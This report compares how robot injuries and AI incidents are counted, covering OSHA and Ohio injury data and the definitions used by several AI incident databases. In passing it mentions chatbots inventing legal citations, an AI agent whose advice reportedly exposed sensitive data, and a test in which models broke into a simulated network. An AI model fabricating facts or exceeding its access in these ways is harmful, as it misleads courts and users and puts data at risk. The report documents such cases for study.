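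NIOSH has presented the two figures differently. When it published the count of 61, it said that robot deaths would probably increase as companies installed more robots and new types came into use. Six years later, the NIOSH slides *Robotics research in other industries* (Carr, 2023) presented the count of 41 under the heading "Traditional robots have a good safety record". Layne's figures show no clear rise up to 2017, with between seven and nine deaths in each five-year period from 1998. But neither count is enough to judge whether the record is good, because that also depends on how many people worked near robots and for how long.

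A search of OSHA's incident reports found 37 robot accidents between 1984 and 2013, 27 of them fatal, according to Anandan (2015) in *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, an article for a robotics industry association. Layne found 32 deaths between 1992 and 2012 alone, so the OSHA search probably missed many. Anandan calls robot deaths rare and compares the 27 with the 4,585 workers who died from all causes at work in 2013, but deaths in any job that few people do would also look rare by that comparison.

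### Severe injuries that were not fatal

For injuries short of death, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, went through OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. They identified 77 accidents involving robots. Since an accident can hurt more than one person or leave one person with several injuries, they counted injuries separately:

| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
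|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, fractures to the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures to the legs and feet |

Counting injuries instead of accidents raises the total from 77 to 93. The pattern of injuries makes physical sense, since a fixed arm can trap a hand and a moving vehicle can run over a foot. Because of this pattern, Sanders and colleagues recommended guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. But amputations are prominent partly because of the reporting rule. Employers must report every work-related amputation, but a fracture only if the worker is admitted to hospital as an in-patient, so the reports can leave out many broken fingers.

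Sanders and colleagues explained the accidents by analysing the text of the final narratives rather than relying on OIICS codes. The analysis had a deductive stage, which started from categories chosen in advance, and an inductive stage, which drew further categories from the text. They looked for patterns in the worker's task, the "precipitating mechanism" (the immediate way the accident did its damage) and the contributing factors. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, citing analyses of OSHA data, lists being pinched or pinned among the most frequent mechanisms in accidents with stationary robots.

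Separating mechanisms from contributing factors avoids some of the difficulty with OIICS, which allows only one secondary source. In the forklift death, the mechanism would be the descending forks, and the contributing factors could include the missed emergency stop, the gap in the sensor field and the employer's procedures, without anyone having to choose between them. But this works only when the narrative includes the factors. Employers supply the reports, and an employer who writes two lines about a crushed hand may not mention a missing guard. Sanders and colleagues asked for more structured and detailed narratives.

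The reports also leave out much of the country because they cover only workplaces under federal jurisdiction. In 2012, OSHA counted 25 states with their own approved safety plans. Some of those plans apply only to public employees, so private employers in those states still report to federal OSHA. Others, including Michigan's and Washington's, cover private employers too. Michigan is a serious omission for a study of robots, because it and Ohio had the most deaths in Layne's count, with six each. In every state, the reports also omit deaths and most injuries that need only outpatient treatment.

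Sanders and colleagues called the 77 accidents "robot-related". ISHN's *The human robot interface*, a trade article, repeated the figure but described the accidents as "77 incidents caused by robots", which is a much stronger claim. A robot-related accident can happen because a worker bypassed a guard, an employer never installed one, or the robot's software failed, and the total does not separate these cases.

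### Compensation claims in Ohio

The largest count comes from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work. For *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched claims to the state's insurance fund. Their search terms were much broader than Layne's and included "manipulator", parts such as "servo motor" and "encoder", misspellings such as "robto", and "automat", which would have matched "automated forklift".

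Suresh and colleagues' keyword search produced 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers read each one and rated it on a five-point scale from definitely related to a robot to definitely not. They accepted a claim if all three gave it one of the top two ratings, and discussed the uncertain ones until they agreed. They accepted 1,076 claims, or 45%. Counting every keyword match would have more than doubled the total.

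Most of these injuries were much less serious than those in the OSHA reports. About 85% of the claims were for medical care with seven or fewer days off work, and only one was for a death. The most common diagnoses were open wounds and bruises. A count limited to workers who lost eight or more days would have included 159 claims.

The rule for counting a claim as robot-related was also broad. Contact with objects or equipment accounted for 623 claims (57.9%), and overexertion and bodily reaction accounted for 222 (20.6%). The second group includes claims from workers who strained their backs lifting robot parts, pushing robotic equipment, or repeatedly loading and unloading a robot. In these cases, the robot may not have touched the worker or even moved.

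Whether these claims belong in the total depends on what the total is meant to measure. If a company installs a fast welding robot and a worker has to feed it parts all day, his bad back is a harm caused by the automation. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), an account of research on warehouse robots, warns that figures for lost workdays can miss chronic and repetitive injuries like this. But the same event code also covers a worker who strains his back carrying a robot arm to a storeroom, which could have happened with any heavy object.

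Even the contact claims include different kinds of accident. In 301 claims an object or piece of equipment struck the worker, in 144 it caught or compressed the worker, and in 165 the worker struck against it, for example by walking into it. Only the first two groups resemble what most people would call an injury by a robot. They make up 445 claims, or 41% of all claims, and in some of those the object may have been a part the robot was holding or something else nearby.

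The reviewers also tried to establish whether the robot had power when the injury happened. It did in 522 claims (48.5%) and did not in 202 (18.8%). A robot without power can still be heavy, sharp or easy to trip over. In the other 352 claims, about a third of the total, the description did not contain enough information to tell, as it was usually only one to three sentences long. Anyone who wanted to count only injuries from robots in operation would have to decide how to treat those claims.

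Suresh and colleagues classified 815 of the claims, about three-quarters, as involving "collaborative" robots. They defined this category by application, including assembly, material handling and welding. Many of the 815 claims therefore probably involved ordinary industrial arms with a person working close by, rather than the newer machines sold as cobots. The claims go back to 2001, and car makers began to use purpose-built collaborative robots on their assembly lines only around 2012, according to Hearl and colleagues.

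### Why the three counts cannot be combined

Suresh and colleagues' study, published in March 2026, is the newest of the three counts. The table sets it beside the other two.

| Count | Coverage | Injuries included | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | Deaths | 41 deaths | 1.6 |
| Sanders and colleagues | Federal OSHA jurisdiction, 2015–2022 | Amputations, eye losses and in-patient hospital stays | 77 accidents | 9.6 |
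| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio state insurance fund, 2001–2020 | Any injury that led to an accepted case in the study | 1,076 claims | 54 |

Adding the totals would count some injuries twice. Ohio is under federal OSHA jurisdiction, so a worker there who lost a finger to a robot in 2016 could appear in both the severe injury reports and the compensation claims. A worker who died could appear in both the claims and the census. The sum would also have large gaps, because minor injuries outside Ohio appear in none of the three sources. The death at the bottling plant could be in Layne's count but not in the other two.

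The averages aren't comparable either. Ohio has more than five times as many cases a year as the severe injury reports, which cover much of the country, mostly because the Ohio data include injuries as minor as a cut or a sore back. The Ohio fund also doesn't cover most very large employers, which insure themselves, and large factories were among the first to use robots. Some workers never file a claim because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system.

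None of the three studies has a suitable measure of workers' exposure to robots, which is needed to calculate an injury rate. The deaths in Layne's study stayed roughly level while annual installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, but this doesn't show that each robot became much safer. The installation figures cover the whole world rather than just the United States, where the deaths occurred, and they count machines rather than the hours that people spent near them.

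The same problem affects the trend in Ohio, where robot claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for every employer. The fall could also reflect fewer people working near robots, more employers insuring themselves, or the pandemic's effect on workplaces in 2020.

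Economists have instead compared overall injury rates in places or firms with more and fewer robots. *The Future of Work is Agentic and Robotic* (Howard, 2025), a presentation by the director of NIOSH, summarises three such studies. Gihleb and colleagues, who studied the United States and Germany, found that exposure to robots reduced annual injuries by 1.2 cases per 100 full-time workers. Filomena and Principe found fewer fatal and nonfatal injuries in Italy, possibly because workers moved to safer tasks. Yang and colleagues found that injury rates in China rose for the first two years after firms adopted robots, with no significant increase afterwards.

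These studies do not require anyone to decide whether a robot caused a particular injury. They also account for injuries prevented when a robot took over a dangerous job, which no search of accident narratives can find. But the overall injury rate can fall even as robots introduce new kinds of accidents. A warehouse that replaced its forklift drivers with laser-guided vehicles might have fewer collisions, but a worker could still be killed by forks that came down by themselves.

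## When an event counts as an AI incident

Researchers who search for robot injuries start from records already required for other purposes, such as insurance claims or employers' reports to OSHA. Editors of AI incident databases have no similar supply of records, so they rely mostly on news reports, court filings and other public documents. They also cover harms for which OIICS has no code, including wrongful arrests, faked videos and invented legal citations. Each database therefore needs its own rule for which events to include. These rules differ mainly in what counts as AI and how closely its behaviour must be connected to the harm.

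### Five questions for an editor

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit group, maintains the AI Incident Database. Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out its current rules, which date from 1 October 2026, in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. They define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". They use the word "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim without judging whether it is true. Each incident gets a number, and later articles about the same event are added to its entry as extra reports.

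An editor who receives a new report works through five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Is there an identifiable AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model?
3. Did the AI help to produce the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source adequately support the essential facts?

Forecasts and general criticism of a technology don't count as incidents because they describe no event. Service outages usually don't count because they do no real harm, even when thousands of users complain. A made-up legal citation counts once a lawyer files it in court, but usually not if someone catches it in a private draft. The harm can be quite small, and Atherton and McGregor give a corrected filing and an unjustified account suspension as examples that may qualify.

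The causal boundary depends on whether a system was implicated in the harm. A system is implicated if it played an important role in the chain of events, even if it was not the only or main cause. To test this, editors ask whether the harm would "probably have occurred in substantially the same way" without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. If so, they leave the event out.

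This is the but-for test with two changes. "Probably" lowers the standard of proof, which is sensible because editors often have only a newspaper article to work from. "In substantially the same way" makes the test easier to pass. Suppose a fraudster clones a young woman's voice to convince her mother that she has been kidnapped, and the mother pays a ransom. He might have got the money by hiring an actress instead, so the cloning may not have been necessary for the loss. But without the cloning, the fraud would not have happened in substantially the same way, so the case qualifies.

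Atherton and McGregor word the test in two ways, and the choice could change whether an event counts as an incident. In one passage, the editor imagines the events without the system's action or output. In a summary table, the editor imagines them without the AI system at all. Under the first wording, the vehicle at the bottling plant was a cause of the man's death, because he would have lived if it had stayed still. Under the second, the answer is uncertain, because a forklift with a driver might also have killed him.

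### Deliberate misuse and ordinary leaks

The database includes harm that people cause on purpose. A scam that uses a deepfake (a synthetic image, video or recording that imitates a real person) counts as an incident even if the software worked exactly as its makers intended. On Hart and Honoré's theory, the fraudster's free and informed act would be the cause and the software a background condition. The database's editors do not have to decide between the two. They list the fraudster as the alleged "deployer", the company that made the tool as the alleged "developer" if a source identifies it, and the tool itself under "implicated systems". This last label records that the system played a role in the events and is not a finding of fault.

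This decision greatly affects the totals. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026 into ten groups. Three of the groups consist mainly of deliberate misuse: scams and impersonation (27 incidents), political influence operations (25) and synthetic sexual images (12). Together they account for 64 incidents, or 43% of those added. Robotaxis, delivery robots and other systems in the physical world account for 18. A database limited to systems that malfunctioned would be much smaller, and physical accidents would make up a larger share of it.

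By contrast, Atherton and McGregor exclude a company whose AI programme exposes its employees' data because of faulty conventional access controls. The programme's purpose was AI, but no AI helped to expose the data. The same leak would have happened if the company had gathered the data for its payroll and kept it behind the same controls.

The database does include a superficially similar case, Incident 1471 in Atherton's list, in which an AI agent inside Meta reportedly gave advice that allegedly exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees. It counts as an AI incident because the system's output contributed to the alleged exposure. Without this distinction, the database would gradually become a record of everything that goes wrong at companies working on AI.

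### When nobody gets hurt

Near harms also count as incidents. For an event to be a near harm, Atherton and McGregor require that it could easily have led to harm and that something outside the system prevented it. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't qualify, because a built-in safeguard contained the problem.

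The two robots may have made the same dangerous movement, but one had a safeguard that worked and the other depended on someone being close enough to a switch. The rule makes sense for estimating how close people came to injury. It is less useful to an engineer who wants to know how often robots move abnormally, because a factory could reduce its near harms to zero by improving the automatic shutdown without making the underlying fault any less common.

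The rule also depends on what counts as part of the system. Atherton and McGregor allow an AI system to include human operators and workflows as well as software and machinery. A worker whose job is to watch the robot and cut the power might therefore be one of the system's own safeguards, so his intervention would not be external. This difficulty doesn't arise in the example, where the worker is just nearby, but many factories do assign someone to watch the robot and cut the power.

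At the bottling plant, the vehicles often stopped when plastic wrap hung into their detection fields. Each stop was a safeguard working as designed, so none would count as a near harm by itself, even though a worker went towards the forks each time. If the worker's colleague had reached the emergency stop before the forks came down, that would have been a near harm.

### One incident or many

When an event repeats or follows from a known incident, an editor has to decide whether to give it a new incident number. A lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry is usually a later stage of the original event, so the editor only adds a report to the existing incident. A new event may be a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system and substantially similar causes and harm. Recording it as a variant avoids creating a separate incident for every repetition, but editors may still create one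 if merging the events would hide something important, such as a different place or institution.

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* why repetition is a particular problem for AI. When millions of people use the same chatbot, false answers can affect thousands of them even if such answers are rare. News reports also merge events before an editor sees them. For example, one entry cited in the paper covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

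Campaigns, by contrast, can inflate the count. Atherton and McGregor let editors record a coordinated operation as one incident and also record an event within it as a separate incident if that event has, for instance, its own victim and date. The same news report can support both entries. Editors are supposed to link the two, but a researcher who adds up the entries will count that event twice.

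The batch from the summer of 2026 shows that the number of incidents can differ greatly from the number of harmful events. Discord, a messaging service, reportedly banned more than 8,000 users wrongly through its automated moderation, which counts as one incident, while two crashes into Chicago bus shelters, two days apart and by delivery robots from different companies, count as two. At least 15 of the quarter's 148 new incidents, about a tenth, concern manipulated or AI-generated media in Kosovo. Atherton, an editor, explains that this is partly because reports about an election there prompted him to work backwards through local coverage. He warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

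### CSET's direct link

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have re-examined part of the database under a different rule. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, require four elements:

- an entity, meaning a person, place or thing, that experiences the harm
- a harm event, or a "harm issue" in which harm could reasonably have occurred
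- an AI system
- a direct link between the harm and a consequence of the AI's behaviour

This rule requires a direct link between the AI and the harm, so the AI's presence alone is not enough. The AI's own functioning must be connected to the harm, and the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. The AI need not malfunction or be the sole cause. Deepfake pornography qualifies, so the rule covers misuse, as the database does.

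A driverless metro train's collision with a wall in Delhi in 2017 fails this test. Hoffmann and Frase accept that the train was AI-powered, but they attribute the crash to staff who failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check, not to the AI. By contrast, they count the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 as an AI incident because the car's software was slow to recognise a pedestrian.

That verdict is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption that is not in the definition. If the train's automation had checked the brakes and refused to move, there might have been no crash, so in that sense the harm would not have occurred had the system "behaved in a different way". Excluding the Delhi crash requires the added assumption that checking the brakes was the staff's job and not the train's. Mill's sentinel raises the same issue, because a failure to act looks like a cause only when someone,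 or something, was supposed to act. CSET's annotators could reject the Delhi crash because they had a clear idea of who should have applied the brakes. If a newer machine's makers and users disagree about which of them is responsible for a check, two annotators could apply the same definition and reach different answers.

The database lists the Delhi crash as Incident 31, but it might not qualify under the current guide because an ordinary train with its brakes off could have hit the wall in much the same way. The entry predates the October 2026 rules, and a total built up over many years can include entries that today's editors would not accept.

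The instructions for annotators are a little looser than the framework. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, which lists the fields that annotators fill in, lets them answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" on whether the technology is linked to the harm. "Yes" requires that the harm "may not have occurred" if the technology had acted differently, which is easier to establish than that it would not have occurred. Two people classify each incident independently and others review the results, but Paeth et al. report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators without eliminating it.

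They also note that, whatever the instructions, it is sometimes impossible to know whether a harm would have happened without the AI's behaviour. That question is about events that never took place, and even the company that built the system may lack the records to answer it.

### Whether an industrial robot is AI

For its work on the database, CSET defines AI as the ability of machines to learn and to perform functions that typically require human intelligence. The definition covers machine learning and other contemporary techniques but excludes rule-based algorithms and "traditional automation technology". Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the exclusion with a formula that doctors used for decades to estimate kidney function. Its adjustment for race understated the risk to Black patients and probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. They consider the formula directly linked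 to the harm but do not count the case because the formula was not AI.

Most industrial robots would probably not qualify as AI for the same reason. A conventional factory arm repeats programmed movements and stops when a sensor or an open gate triggers a fixed rule. It can crush a worker without learning or predicting anything. Of the 41 deaths that Layne found between 1992 and 2017, 34 involved stationary robots, most of which were probably traditional automation in CSET's sense. An arm that uses a trained vision system to find parts in a bin would be more likely to qualify, as would a mobile robot that has learned to recognise people. The annotators' instructions recommend "maybe" when AI is hard to tell from an automated or rule-based system.

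Requiring a direct link would exclude still more robot injuries, including the Ohio compensation claims in which the robot had no power or the worker strained his back lifting robot parts. The robot's behaviour played no part in those injuries, whatever software it ran at other times.

The exclusion can also leave out very large harms. Hoffmann and Frase mention the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, as harms that implicated an algorithmic system. If an annotator classed the flight-control software as traditional automation, the crashes would not be counted as AI harms, however clear the link between the software and the deaths. Someone using the resulting figures to judge the safety of automation in general would miss more deaths from this one decision than from all of Layne's cases.

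### What the definition does to the sector counts

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give the number of annotated incidents in each sector and how many of them meet CSET's definition of AI harm. The table shows the larger sectors and manufacturing.

| Sector | All annotated incidents | Incidents that meet CSET's definition | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
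| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Manufacturing | 3 | None shown | – |

Applying the definition changes the mix of incidents as well as their number. Law enforcement and education start with 16 and 15 incidents, but afterwards law enforcement has more than twice as many as education. Transport loses seven incidents, a quarter of its total, presumably including the Delhi crash.

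The manufacturing figure fits the expectation that factory robots would fail CSET's test, but three incidents are far too few to confirm it. The charts do not show which of the four elements an excluded incident lacked, so the three could have failed because the machine was not AI, its behaviour had no direct link to the harm, or there was no identifiable victim. The chart also leaves the second manufacturing figure blank rather than showing a zero.

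Annotators can enter more than one sector for an incident, so adding the rows together can count the same incident more than once. A delivery robot that hits a shopper, for example, could appear under both transport and retail. The sector entries in the charts total 268 before the definition is applied and 174 afterwards, while Paeth and colleagues reported 214 annotated incidents in 2024. The 21 remaining transport incidents may not all be accidents, because CSET's definition includes harm issues, in which nobody was hurt.

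### The OECD's definition and its monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published its own definitions in May 2024. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, these define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, human or other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Events that could plausibly lead to such harm but have not done so are an AI hazard.

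If a worker stops a robot just in time to prevent harm, the AI Incident Database counts the event as an incident, but the OECD would count it as a hazard. For actual harm, however, the OECD's definition is broader because it includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly and harm that results from developing one. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD article introducing the definitions, says that experts and policymakers spent more than 18 months on them and left governments room to choose which incidents to address.

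The OECD applies the definitions to news reports largely by software:

1. A news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events.
2. The monitor takes the events that carry tags such as "artificial intelligence", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition".
3. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
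4. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common label among them can overrule the label for the event.
5. Another model writes a summary and compares it with the closest existing summaries, to decide whether the event is already in the monitor.

The OECD adds articles to an event for up to four days and warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. An accident that returns to the news a year later, when an investigator reports or a trial begins, could therefore be counted again. In the AI Incident Database, an editor would normally add the new article to the existing entry.

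The entries for 1 December 2026 on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* show how broadly it counts incidents. One incident concerns data centres in the United States that have displaced farmland and polluted water. The entry fits the OECD's wording because building data centres is part of developing AI, but CSET would find no direct link because no AI system acted on the farms. Another incident combines a real cyberattack in Canada with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in Britain. The Canadian attack also appears as a separate incident, apparently a duplicate that the software failed to merge.

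An entry from South Korea is a real example of overdetermination. People used AI tools to remove the masking from parole records, exposing the personal data of 507 individuals. According to the monitor's summary, they also did it by simple copying and pasting. If copying and pasting was enough to expose all the data, the AI was not a but-for cause of the exposure. An editor of the AI Incident Database would have to ask whether the harm would have happened in substantially the same way without the AI, and might well leave the case out, although the OECD lists it as an incident.

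### Comparing the totals

Given these differences, it would be surprising if the databases agreed on how many incidents there have been. The table gives recent figures.

| Collection | What it counts | Total | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incidents and near harms that editors admit | Numbers up to 1,618 in the latest roundup | 148 from May to July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news, mostly classified by software | About 19,533 in early December 2026 | About 600 in three weeks |
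| CSET annotations | Incidents from the AI Incident Database that CSET examined | 214 in 2024 | – |

The OECD's total is about 12 times as large as the AI Incident Database's, but the gap doesn't measure how much AI harm the database missed, because the OECD also counts hazards. One example is a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse, which the database would treat as speculation. The figures also come from different months, and the database's highest incident number slightly overstates its active entries if editors have since merged any duplicates.

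The gap is widening. The OECD monitor had about 18,935 entries around 10 November 2026 and gained nearly 600 in the following three weeks, or about 28 a day. The AI Incident Database gained 362 in all of 2025, according to Globaia, a website that compiles AI incidents and credits the figure to Stanford's AI Index. The OECD's methodology page gives the monitor's daily average as about 10 in one place and 30 in another, and only the higher figure fits the monitor's growth over those three weeks.

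In 2023, Hoffmann and Frase noticed a similar disagreement between the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public collection. Both showed a steep rise, but their counts differed substantially, probably because they used different definitions and collection methods. According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, AIAAIC's definition covers sudden public events, such as crises and losses, that cause or could cause harm. It uses one term for actual and potential harm, whereas the OECD uses two.

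Agreement between collections can also be misleading, because they may share sources. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, according to its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Its figures therefore do not independently confirm the database's, and adding the two together would count the same incidents twice.

Trends within a single collection are only slightly safer to interpret than comparisons between collections. In TIME, Booth (2026) cited the AI Incident Database's figures, including a 50% yearly rise from 2022 to 2024, as evidence that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer. Such a rise may partly reflect more harm, but it may also come from wider use of AI, more press attention, or editors having more time to search old newspapers. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all the AI news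 it monitors, but that share could fall simply because journalists wrote more about AI companies' profits.

### Broad admission or a strict link

The argument for counting a broad range of events as AI incidents is strongest when the aim is prevention. Other high-risk fields systematically collect near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that no widely adopted system does this for AI. They also report the argument that broad reporting reveals harms that look trivial individually but are severe in aggregate. For example, one wrongly suspended account is an annoyance, but 8,000 suggest a fault in the moderation software.

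Admitting incidents broadly also suits the limited evidence available. Early reports rarely establish exactly what the software did, and developers seldom publish technical details. An editor who required proof of a direct link between the software and the harm would have to reject many real AI harms, most often where the company had disclosed least. This seemingly neutral rule could therefore favour secretive companies.

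A strict link is better for working out how much harm AI's own behaviour does. If the Delhi crash counts as a harm from AI, an engineer might try to improve the train's software when the remedy was a better maintenance check. If lost farmland counts, a rise in the total could mean either that AI systems have become more dangerous or that companies have built more data centres. Wide reporting also takes time. Sidhu and colleagues note the burden on the people who file reports and the authorities that receive them, especially if someone has to review each one by hand.

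These positions conflict less than they appear to, because deciding whether to admit an event is separate from deciding whether an AI system caused the harm. A database can admit an event on weak evidence and then record how strong the link between the system and the harm is, as CSET's annotators do with "yes", "no" and "maybe". Broad admission is the better default because a researcher who wants a strict count can filter the collection but cannot recover events that an editor rejected.

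This approach is better only if someone does the labelling. CSET had annotated 214 incidents when the database held more than 750, and Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that nobody had applied any of the database's taxonomies to the whole collection. Most users therefore see the broad total without the labels that would let them narrow it. The monitor tries to automate this work, which allows it to cover more incidents, but it contains duplicates and has classified a simulated attack as actual harm.

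### The forklift death as an AI incident

The death at the bottling plant clearly meets most of the database's five criteria. It was a specific event with a victim, and the state's investigation is the kind of public source editors prefer. The vehicle was implicated because it resumed its task and lowered its forks onto the man. He had not pressed the emergency stop, but the system does not have to be the only cause.

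The open question is whether the vehicle was an AI system. Atherton and McGregor include perception among the capabilities that count as AI. A vehicle that navigates by laser and stops for obstacles perceives its surroundings in a sense, but so does an automatic door, so an editor could reasonably decide either way.

Under CSET's rule the death has an identifiable victim, a harm event and a direct link, because the forklift itself made the fatal movement. But the investigators described lasers, reflectors and an automatic restart, with nothing to suggest that the forklift had learned any of its behaviour. An annotator would probably class it as traditional automation, or choose "maybe". The forklift case therefore fails the rule because the vehicle probably had no AI, whereas the Delhi case fails because the train's AI had no direct link to the harm.

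The OECD defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A machine that stops for an obstacle and restarts when the obstacle disappears might qualify on a generous reading of "infers". The death would then count as an incident without relying on the word "indirectly". The monitor might still never have found it, because a local story about a man crushed by a forklift may carry no AI tag, and the details of the automatic restart appeared in the investigators' narrative more than two years later.

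| Rule | Did the system's behaviour contribute? | Was it an AI system? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Arguable | Depends on the editor |
| CSET taxonomy | Yes, by a direct link | Probably not | Excluded, or "maybe" |
| OECD definition | Yes, directly | Arguable | Incident on a generous reading |

If the forklift had used a camera and a trained neural network instead of the laser sensor, and the network had failed to detect the man under the forks, the death would have qualified under all three rules. As warehouses switch to forklifts with neural networks, a count based on CSET's definition could rise even if the number of workers killed by driverless forklifts stays the same.

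## Sorting causes into AI, human and other

The best-known scheme for labelling the causes of events in a database comes from the AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. Coders must label the "entity" that caused each harm as AI, human or other. The choice is easy when a fraudster uses AI as a tool, but much harder when human error and a machine fault both contribute to the harm.

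### Three fields with one label each

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) calls the scheme a causal taxonomy. The taxonomy has three fields, and each risk gets exactly one label in each field.

| Field | Label | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | "caused by a decision or action made by an AI system" |
| Entity | Human | "caused by a decision or action made by humans" |
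| Entity | Other | Arises from interaction between people and AI "rather than either agent alone", or the entity is ambiguous or unspecified |
| Intent | Intentional | "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| Intent | Unintentional | "an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| Intent | Other | The intention is not clear |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | Before anyone deploys the AI |
| Timing | Post-deployment | After training and deployment |
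| Timing | Other | Both phases, or no clear time |

The wording is unclear in places when applied to accidents. A failure to press an emergency stop is not obviously a "decision or action", and the definition of intent does not specify whose goal is meant.

"Other" also has three definitions. Slattery and colleagues' paper includes joint causes. The project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, defines it only as "some other reason or ambiguous". The AI Incident Database, which displays the labels for real incidents, defines the entity as whatever a source presents as the "main cause", and keeps "other" for causes that are ambiguous or neither human nor AI. A coder following the paper can therefore label a joint cause "other", but the database's definition requires deciding first which cause was the main one.

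### Risks in documents and incidents in the news

Researchers have applied the taxonomy to two very different datasets. One consists of 1,725 risks that Slattery and colleagues extracted from 74 published documents. These risks are descriptions of what might go wrong, whether or not it has happened, and some are as broad as "privacy risks". A single reviewer coded each of the 1,480 risks that had enough detail, following the wording of the source documents.

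The other is MIT's AI Incident Tracker, in which a language model labels real events from the AI Incident Database. The tracker now has 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the model reads the reports on an incident, summarises them, chooses the labels and writes a short justification. The AI Incident Database displays labels for 988 of these incidents.

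| Entity | Risks in documents | Labelled incidents |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 42% | 71% (699) |
| Human | 38% | 28% (281) |
| Other | 21% | 1% (8) |

The first column describes how people who write about AI risk phrase their warnings. Each risk counts once, whether it might harm one person or millions. Slattery and colleagues nevertheless suggest that regulators could address the human share (which they give there as 37%) with training requirements and the AI share with technical standards. The percentages are a poor guide to how much effort to put into each, because the repository does not record how likely or severe the risks are.

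The second column covers real events, but only those that editors had already connected to AI, and it is probably out of date. The language model labelled 42% of the 988 incidents as intentional, whereas the MIT AI Risk Initiative now puts the figure for the whole Tracker at about half. Its timeline of incidents shows the human share rising every year from 2021 to 2025, so the current human share is likely to be above 28%.

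The human share may have risen without AI systems becoming more reliable. Around half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, and a person is usually responsible for a deepfake. More deepfake fraud would raise the human share even if every other system failed as often as before.

The entity and intent fields can refer to different parties. Of the 988 incidents, 416 are labelled "intentional". Only 289 incidents are labelled "human" (281) or "other" (eight), so at least 127 must be labelled both "AI" and "intentional". The database's example of an intentional risk is an AI that someone has deliberately programmed to deceive, where the intention is the programmer's. A researcher who searched for the two labels to find AIs pursuing harmful goals of their own could therefore collect many cases of people using AI as they intended.

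### A scam, a court filing and a forklift

The simplest case is a fraudster who clones a daughter's voice to get a ransom from her mother. The labels are "human" because he made the decision, "intentional" because he wanted the outcome, and "post-deployment" because the software was already in use. They leave out the software's contribution, but few people would dispute that the fraudster was the main cause.

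Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, and it invents several. She files them in court without checking. The court would not have been misled without both the invention and the filing. Under the paper's definition, the label should be "other" because the harm came from an interaction. Under the database's definition, a coder could choose "AI" because the system generated false content, or "human" because the definition includes improper use of AI. If the lawyer believed the cases were real, her act was voluntary but not informed, so she would not be the sole cause under Hart and Honoré's theory either.

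A coder might instead classify an incident by its consequence. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of failures in language model systems, has one class for invented output and another for legal liability. Its author and a second annotator both noticed that incidents with invented legal material fitted either class, and both chose liability. They agreed completely, but a count of invented output based on their labels would miss those incidents.

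The forklift death at the bottling plant could receive any of the three entity labels. "AI" fits if the vehicle counts as an AI system, because it resumed its task and lowered its forks. "Human" fits because the man reached under the forks without pressing the emergency stop. "Other" fits the interaction between the man and the vehicle. Under the database's wording, "Other" also fits if the coder decides that the vehicle was an ordinary machine, and so neither human nor AI.

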